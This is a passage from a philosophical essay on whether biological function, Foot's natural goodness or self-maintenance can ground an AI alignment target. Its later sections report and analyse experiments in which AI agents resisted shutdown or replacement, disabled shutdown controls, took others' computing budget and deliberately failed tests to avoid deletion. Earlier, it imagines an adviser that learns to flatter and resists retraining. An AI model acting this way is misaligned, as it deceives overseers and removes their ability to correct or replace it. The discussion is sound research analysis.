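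The philosopher Wayne Sumner distinguished how well a life goes for the one who lives it from how good a specimen that individual is, and confusing the two may be the underlying mistake. Someone might look back with pride on a life spent perfecting a talent and still wish it had been more enjoyable. Dussault applies the distinction to the honeybee, whose sting has the function of protecting the hive. A bee usually dies after stinging, so one with a defective sting may live longer and suffer less. Salmon wear themselves out swimming upriver to spawn, and one that lost its way and stayed at sea might be better off. The defective bee and the lost salmon are poor specimens, but it is odd to say that their defects are bad for them.

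Dussault concludes that functions are a guide to health rather than welfare, and suggests that being capable of health may be enough to make an organism a candidate for moral concern. The weed would then qualify despite Sumner's argument. But this view would need a new argument, because the original one assumed that morality is about making things go better or worse for somebody, and a healthy sting doesn't benefit the bee that dies using it.

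### What a trained network is for

Training repeatedly adjusts a neural network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) call this a form of artificial selection and say that a configuration of weights has its function because of its role in reducing error.

A strict selected-effects theorist could object that a network's weights do not reproduce. Even Garson's wider theory requires a population, and most training adjusts one network instead of choosing among many, so it is more like Sober's music lessons than his entrance exam. But developers also compare trained models and release the ones that perform best, which is something like the exam. On Basl's view the objection hardly matters, because deliberate design is enough to give a thing ends.

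Some networks may have goals as well as functions. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, compares AlexNet, which learned to label pictures from examples with the right answers attached, with a system that learned to play Atari games from the score. AlexNet's answer to one picture has no effect on the next picture. A move in a game affects what the player faces next, so the game-player has to learn which moves pay off later. It keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward to expect from each move, and after each move it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

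R + γQ(next) − Q(current)

where R is the immediate reward, Q(next) is the estimated value of the best move now available, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose a move scores nothing but leads to a position worth 10, γ is 0.9, and the system had valued the move at 2. The result is 0 + 9 − 2 = 7, so the estimate goes up, and the system becomes more likely to make a move whose only merit is where it leads. Butlin thinks this is enough for the system to have a goal and to be an agent in a minimal sense. AlexNet has only a function.

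Suppose that an AI adviser trained on human feedback learned to flatter ministers because flattery scored well. Flattery would then be a selected function of some part of its network, just as pumping blood is a selected function of the heart. If the adviser's alignment target were to honour every selected function, it would have a reason to protect its own flattery and to object if the government wanted to retrain it. If the government ran a million copies, there would be a million such claims to weigh against those of the citizens.

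One way out is to say that an AI gets its functions from people. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that the functions relevant to what a network's internal states represent come from what people design, deploy or use the system to do. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has that function even if its training only rewarded predicting the next word. Its parts have functions too, although no engineer knows what they do. Roman builders didn't know which minerals made their concrete last in seawater, but those minerals still had that function. On this account, the adviser's function is to advise, and its flattery is a malfunction. That seems right, but it makes human purposes the standard, and the biological anchor was meant to replace those.

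A defender of the anchor could instead honour only the functions that natural selection produced. This would exclude the adviser, but it would also exclude Arto. The defender would still have to explain why a history of births and deaths would give something a moral claim when a history of training doesn't.

The remaining option is to require a mind. Basl thinks a machine would matter morally if it were conscious and had attitudes towards its experiences. Sensation alone wouldn't be enough, since a being that felt what we call pain but couldn't mind it would be no worse off for feeling it. This is nearly the reverse of Dearnaley's view that moral status depends on evolutionary origin and consciousness is irrelevant. Basl had in mind machines like IBM's Watson, and he saw no evidence that they had attitudes. Even if they did, he argued, nobody could tell what they liked or disliked, so people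 had an excuse for ignoring it. He expected people to lose that excuse once they had good reason to think they were creating conscious machines and some idea of what those machines cared about.

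## Human nature and self-maintenance as other sources of purpose

Arto, the imagined organism made from lifeless chemicals, has no ancestors, but it still dies if its membrane stops working. This suggests looking for purpose in what a living thing is or does now, rather than in what selection favoured in the past. Two 2026 proposals about AI do this. *Alignment to What?* starts from human nature, while Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, starts from the way organisms keep themselves going.

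### Triangles, hearts and people

*Alignment to What?* separates an alignment target from its ground, which is what makes it the right target. Two proposals could give an AI the same target, protecting health, one because people want health and the other because a rule requires it. *Alignment to What?* objects to both grounds because somebody chose the outcome or laid down the rule. Whoever gains control of the system can choose differently, and nobody can show that the new target is mistaken.

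The essay's alternative is a standard based on what a thing is. For example, a father teaching his daughter to draw tells her that a triangle ought to have three straight sides. A triangle drawn with four sides is wrong, so he isn't just expressing a taste. The essay applies the same reasoning to its example of the defective heart. It concludes that people flourish by living in accordance with the kind of being they are, which medicine and other sciences can investigate.

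In the triangle example, whether the drawing is correct depends on what the child is trying to draw. If she meant to draw a square, the same four lines would be correct, and geometry doesn't determine which shape she should draw. No one's intention sets the standard for a heart, so calling a heart defective requires a theory of function, and existing theories conflict in many cases.

The essay makes its boldest claim about conflicts between people. Gabriel considered aligning AI with people's objective interests but objected that stealing can serve a thief's interests and scapegoating an innocent person can serve a community's. The essay replies that both acts are contrary to the victim's good, which nobody should weigh against other people's. It holds that using an innocent person as a mere means is "excluded before any calculation begins".

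That rule is attractive, but medicine can't establish it. A doctor can say that the punishment would injure the scapegoat and that a riot would injure others. The ban on trading one injury against the other is a moral premise, and the essay postpones its defence. The rule also doesn't help when nobody is being used. If two patients need the last dose of a drug, facts about human nature show only that both need it. The adviser's dilemma is similar. Neither the survival policy nor the welfare policy treats anyone as a mere means, and life and health are both human goods, so neither the rule nor facts about human nature rank the two policies.

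An objective standard would not necessarily prevent capture either. When a commenter doubted that objective knowledge of this kind exists, the essay's author compared flourishing to physics, where people can be wrong because there is something to be wrong about. This is a fair reply, but the people who control an AI system would still decide which account of human nature it used. Aristotle thought some people were slaves by nature. The Catholic Church, drawing on natural law, teaches that contraception is wrong because it separates sex from procreation, while many other people think family planning is part of living well. Better evidence about human abilities counts against Aristotle, but it is hard to think of an observation that would settle the dispute about contraception.

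### How "wolves hunt in packs" becomes a standard

The best-known modern version of this approach is the philosopher Philippa Foot's *Natural Goodness* (2001). As Land explains in *Natural Goodness in Philippa Foot*, Foot opposed theories on which calling something good merely expresses approval or recommends it. On such a theory, praising an oak's roots might mean saying which roots one should choose if one were an oak, which Foot found absurd.

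She based her alternative on the philosopher Michael Thompson's analysis of sentences such as "wolves hunt in packs". In *Apprehending Human Form*, Thompson (2007) imagines a biologist who finds a tiny jellyfish on a reef, with short tentacles and too many mouths, and takes it for a deformed member of a known species, the cross jelly. Then she finds that the reef is full of them, and so is another reef many miles away. She names the new species the umbrella jelly and writes in its natural history that it has 144 tentacles and lays hundreds of eggs that develop into adults.

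These statements aren't statistics. Jellies lose tentacles, so the average is probably not 144. If a jelly lays 500 eggs and the population stays level, nearly all the eggs must die. But "the egg develops into an adult" still correctly describes how umbrella jellies live, because it belongs to a connected account in which each part and activity helps to explain the others. This account describes what Thompson calls a life form.

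The natural history of a life form also supplies a standard for judging its members. A jelly with 143 tentacles is missing one if its kind normally has 144. The first specimen would have been badly deformed as a cross jelly, but it was a nearly perfect umbrella jelly. Thompson compares a life form to a language, and a sentence that is wrong in one language can likewise be correct in another.

Foot extends the analysis to conduct. Wolves hunt in packs, so something is wrong with a wolf that eats its share of the kill but never joins the hunt. Humans depend on being able to trust one another's promises, so something is wrong with a person who breaks them whenever it pays. Foot thinks this judgement has the same structure as a judgement about roots or eyesight, although it evaluates a person's will.

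### Which human habits count?

People keep promises, tell lies, care for the sick and fight wars. A full natural history of humans would include all of this, so Foot needs a way to decide which habits set a standard. For plants and animals, she asks what part a feature plays in survival and reproduction. A peacock without a bright tail is defective because he needs one to attract a mate, but a blue tit without the blue patch on its head isn't defective if the patch does nothing for the bird. By the same test, left-handed people aren't defective, although most people are right-handed.

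The test helps less with lying and war, since lies have saved people from their enemies and wars have won land and food. It also seems to imply that a decision to have no children is defective. Foot denies this, because she thinks human good differs from the good of plants and animals, and that people can have other reasons for how they live. Her view is sensible, but it means that something besides survival and reproduction determines which human habits are good, and we can't learn what that is from a natural history that records both the wars and the nursing.

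Millum (2006), in *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil*, uses evolutionary biology to argue against Foot and Thompson's account of natural goodness. He argues that Millikan's proper functions better explain our talk about what living things' traits are for, so we should follow the evolutionary account where the two disagree. But selection can favour vicious traits, perhaps including some human cruelty, so a person whose evolved traits all performed their functions might be far from virtuous. Millum concludes that natural goodness isn't the same kind of thing as moral goodness. Levy (2009) likewise grants that Foot may have described some sort of goodness, but argues that it can't support a fairly traditional list of virtues or serve as a foundation for practical rationality.

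### The Aristotelian reply

Foot's defenders can answer that Millum has changed the subject, because "life form" isn't a concept of evolutionary biology. In *Natural Goodness*, Foot says that calling a feature an adaptation places it in the history of a species, whereas its function, in her sense, is the part it plays in the lives of the species' members at a given time. The biologist on the reef can work out what a jelly's bell does without knowing anything about its ancestors, just as Harvey could work out what the heart does. So discovering that selection favoured cruelty wouldn't by itself show that cruelty is part of living well as a human.

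Thompson recognises that the theory might look like a "vulgar evolutionary ethics" that turns morality into a branch of biology. He answers that people learn about jellyfish only by observing them, whereas they know the human form from the inside as well, because thinking and acting are parts of human life.

This is a good defence of Foot, at least if there is more than one legitimate concept of function. But it also means her ethics isn't a biological anchor. Nobody could find the target by studying genes or fossils, and if Thompson is right, even observing people's behaviour wouldn't be enough. Eckert (2025) reports the objection that Thompson's version abandons naturalism for something closer to Kant, who held that we can know some principles independently of experience. Eckert hopes to support the project with recent work on purpose in biology and on causal powers. But the more the theory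 relies on evolutionary biology, the more vulnerable it is to Millum's objection.

One can also accept only part of the theory. In *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, Thompson divides it into three layers, each depending on the one before, and complains that critics usually confuse them. Someone might agree with everything he says about jellyfish and still doubt that justice has the same role in human life as tentacles have in the life of a jellyfish.

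### Why heed the norm?

The philosopher John McDowell imagined a wolf that gains the ability to reason. It may agree that wolves hunt in packs and that packs need hunters, and still ask why it shouldn't stay behind and share the meat later. Repeating that wolves need to cooperate doesn't answer the question, because this wolf wants to know what reason it has to take part.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) notes that Foot changed her mind about whether everyone has reason to be moral. In 1972 she argued that a person who cared nothing for morality might have no reason to follow it and need not be irrational. In *Natural Goodness* she holds that recognising moral reasons is part of reasoning well as a human. On this view, a man who sees no reason to keep his promises reasons badly, just as a short-sighted man sees badly, whether or not he minds. If he asks for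 a reason to reason well, Foot thinks nobody could give him one. This is a respectable answer, but it will persuade only people who already accept that moral considerations are reasons.

Human nature can't supply a purpose for an AI system, because an AI isn't human and the human form sets no standard for its reasoning. *Alignment to What?* proposes that the AI should be oriented towards what it knows, including what is good for people. But knowing what is good for a creature doesn't make one care about it. A rat-catcher may know better than anyone what makes rats thrive without wanting them to. A promised second part of the essay is meant to close this gap by defending Aquinas's doctrine that the true and the good are the same reality considered in two ways. Without that doctrine, the AI's makers still have to decide that it should promote human flourishing and train it to do so.

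### Values from self-production

Heylighen explains value through autopoiesis, or "self-production", a term from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. A living cell continually makes its own parts, including the membrane that holds together the chemical reactions that make them. It needs a constant supply of energy and materials to do this, and it dies if the process stops. Some conditions therefore help the cell and others threaten it, and Heylighen takes this difference to be the origin of good and bad. A river also depends on a supply, but in a drought it does nothing to find more water, whereas a plant sends its roots deeper.

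He returns to ancestry to explain how organisms tell good conditions from bad, using the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of "vicarious selectors". If an animal eats a poisonous berry and dies, natural selection has removed the animal. Another animal might taste that the berry is bitter and spit it out. It survives because its sense of taste has removed the bad action instead. Taste is a vicarious selector because it substitutes for natural selection.

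Other selectors work further ahead. Pain makes an animal pull away from a thorn, and an animal that can imagine the pain avoids the bush altogether. Even the membrane of a simple cell is a selector, since it admits food and keeps out many poisons. No selector is perfect (some sweet fruit is poisonous, for example), so evolution kept adding selectors that compensate for the failings of older ones. Heylighen stresses that they don't add up to a single score for the organism to maximise. For example, a hungry person eats without restraint, then remembers wanting to lose weight once the hunger has eased.

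He holds that language models have no drive of their own. A model doesn't make its own parts, and it stops if the electricity fails, since the data centre's staff maintain the supply. It produces answers for other people, who also give it its goals. Developers and users select models for usefulness, so he expects models to flatter people rather than try to dominate them. He also argues that feelings require a self-maintaining body, and concludes that today's models can't suffer. In his terms, they have "acquired preferences", which they learn from human writing and feedback, but no "inherent values".

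Heylighen explains where values come from, but he doesn't propose that AI should serve fitness. He recommends that AI systems learn to apply human ethical values, with guardrails against harmful requests. Moore's open question argument doesn't apply to this recommendation, because Heylighen doesn't define "good" as whatever keeps organisms alive. The recommendation still needs its own bridge premise, that AI ought to follow human ethics.

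It also has to deal with the variety of human ethics. Heylighen points out that authors usually write what their readers find morally acceptable, so a model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly condemn it. But readers in some periods found slavery acceptable. On controversial questions, he expects a model to describe several points of view or, at best, combine them, and he counts this as a strength. A government that consulted such a model about the survival and welfare policies might get an excellent account of the considerations on each side, but it would still have to choose between the policies itself.

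### Resisting shutdown without a drive

Heylighen concludes that people needn't fear an AI that seeks power or its own survival. But the usual argument for that fear is that staying switched on is useful for almost any goal, so an AI with nearly any goal will try to stay on, even if it has no inner drive to do so.

He answers with a calculation. If a model writes 500 words and chooses each from a vocabulary of 10,000, the number of possible answers is

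10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰

No computer could compare every option, and an AI that tried to remove every possible obstacle to its goal would face an even larger search. Language models avoid such searches by producing a continuation that is plausible in context. Heylighen thinks that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would therefore never suggest using human bodies as raw material.

The calculation shows that nobody can find the best plan by examining every plan, but it leaves open whether an AI can find one that works. Heylighen gives another example, chess, which has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences of moves, yet chess programs beat the best human players while examining a minute fraction of them. An AI also doesn't need to remove every obstacle to be hard to control, since a single command may be enough to cancel a shutdown.

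*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a better objection. Agents can have several goals, and what serves one may frustrate another. An assistant whose goals include finishing a report and obeying its user has a reason to stay on and a reason to switch off when told to. Nobody can predict what it will do without knowing which goals it has and how much each counts.

Experiments from 2026 suggest that many agents sometimes protect themselves. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models decisions about matters such as their own shutdown, replacement or loss of access. The agents resisted or stalled in 26 percent of runs, and the rate ranged from 4 to 64 percent depending on the model. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) used more ordinary office tasks and looked for shortcuts such as disabling a shutdown control or taking another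 team's computing budget. The agents took such shortcuts in only 5 percent of runs. The rate rose by about 16 percentage points when the task was impossible without the shortcut, which suggests that the agents often took it to finish the job.

Heylighen could accept much of this evidence. In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, a coding agent resisted uninstalling itself in 10 percent of runs, but in 54 percent when its memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. That looks more like concern for the clinic than for itself. Agents don't always put survival first, either. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), simulated agents were told to cross a lethal poison zone to fetch treasure. The danger made some agents less likely to obey, but three larger models obeyed every time.

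Other results are harder to reconcile with his optimism. Zhang and colleagues gave agents a knowledge test and found deliberately wrong answers in 5 percent of runs when the score had no consequences, and in 24 percent when a high score would lead to the agent's replacement and deletion. They define self-preservation by the agents' behavior and don't claim to know their motives.

Heylighen's own theory could explain this behaviour. If models pick up values from human writing, they may also pick up a preference for survival, as Dearnaley thinks they do. That preference would be acquired and wouldn't require a metabolism. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) instead explains the behaviour as a side effect of training systems to pursue goals competently. On either explanation, Heylighen can be right that models lack an inherent drive to survive and still be wrong to dismiss the danger.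 An agent that cancels its shutdown to finish a task may be just as hard to stop as one that does so out of fear.

### Survival as the only goal

Jamie Freestone argues that if anything deserves to be called a goal, it is self-perpetuation, and that other apparent goals exist because they helped living things to last. This reverses the usual argument, which treats survival as a means to an AI's goals. His example is a bacterium that glows inside the Hawaiian bobtail squid. The light hides the squid's silhouette from predators below, and the squid feeds the bacteria sugar. He thinks it would be backward to treat the bacteria's survival as a by-product of their glowing. He expects AI to follow the same pattern, because an AI that doesn't keep itself going will disappear, whatever its makers asked it to do.

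He admits that part of this is a tautology, since things that are bad at lasting tend not to last. That helps explain which things are still around, but not what they aim at. A thing can also last without putting its own survival first, because somebody else looks after it. Medieval cathedrals are still standing because people repair them, and AI models likewise stay in use while people find them worth running.

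Boudry and Friederich (2025) develop this point in *The Selfish Machine*. They argue that even ruthless competition between companies needn't favour selfish AI systems, because people plan which systems to build and keep. But they agree that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could gravely endanger society. Freestone thinks that an AI more capable than people in general would kill us, and that nobody should build one.

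### Putting a survival drive into AI

Others hope to use an AI's drive to survive to make it safer. *Superintelligence Alignment Proposal* assumes that natural selection will eventually shape AI more than its designers do, and suggests that a survival-seeking AI might be safe if its idea of itself included humanity, because it would then protect people as part of protecting itself. But people will give up a leg to save their lives, and an AI that regarded humanity as part of itself might likewise sacrifice many individuals to preserve the rest.

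In the 2019 preprint *Survival Egoism*, Castiglione Ferrari proposes copying the structure of the human mind, which he thinks evolution built in layers. The deepest layer is survival egoism, a drive to protect one's own body, mind and offspring. Concern for family, friends, country and finally humanity developed above it because cooperation improved people's chances of survival. He doesn't want to give AI survival egoism. He would keep the layered structure but replace "survival of the fittest" at its base with another principle, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics or devotion to humanity. He expects that the AI would never feel this principle as a restriction to escape, because everything else in its mind would grow from it.

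He considers the objection that a clever enough AI could rewrite its own foundation. He replies that no ordinary person would agree to such a change, because it would mean the death of their present self, which survival egoism prevents them from accepting. But he has removed survival egoism from the AI. An AI devoted to humanity might still refuse because an altered version would help humanity less. That would keep it from corrupting itself, but it would also give it a reason to resist if its makers had described the principle badly and wanted to correct it.

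Castiglione Ferrari also concedes that a selfish programmer could put a malicious principle at the base. He answers that nobody has built such a being yet, so people are still free to choose well. His proposal therefore relies on people to supply the value and takes at most a design for the mind from evolution.

Adding an actual survival drive would make an AI harder to replace. Suppose an AI adviser's work is worth 10 units a year and a new version's would be worth 12. An adviser that cares only about the quality of the advice will hand over the job. If it also values its own continuation at 3 units, staying is worth 13 and it has a reason to resist. It would still give way to a successor worth 14, so in this example the drive blocks modest improvements but not large ones. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. It compares a model's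 verdicts on the same upgrade when the model itself would be replaced and when it wouldn't. According to Zhang and colleagues, models favoured themselves most when the successor was only slightly better.

Heylighen ends by warning that AI agents could develop a drive to spread without anyone designing it. If agents could copy themselves, and the copies varied, selection would favour the ones that spread most, whether or not they were useful to anyone. Agents that needed electricity to make more copies might start competing with people for it. They could then evolve inherent values, as organisms did, and those values might conflict with ours. He therefore advises against giving AI agents the power to replicate.
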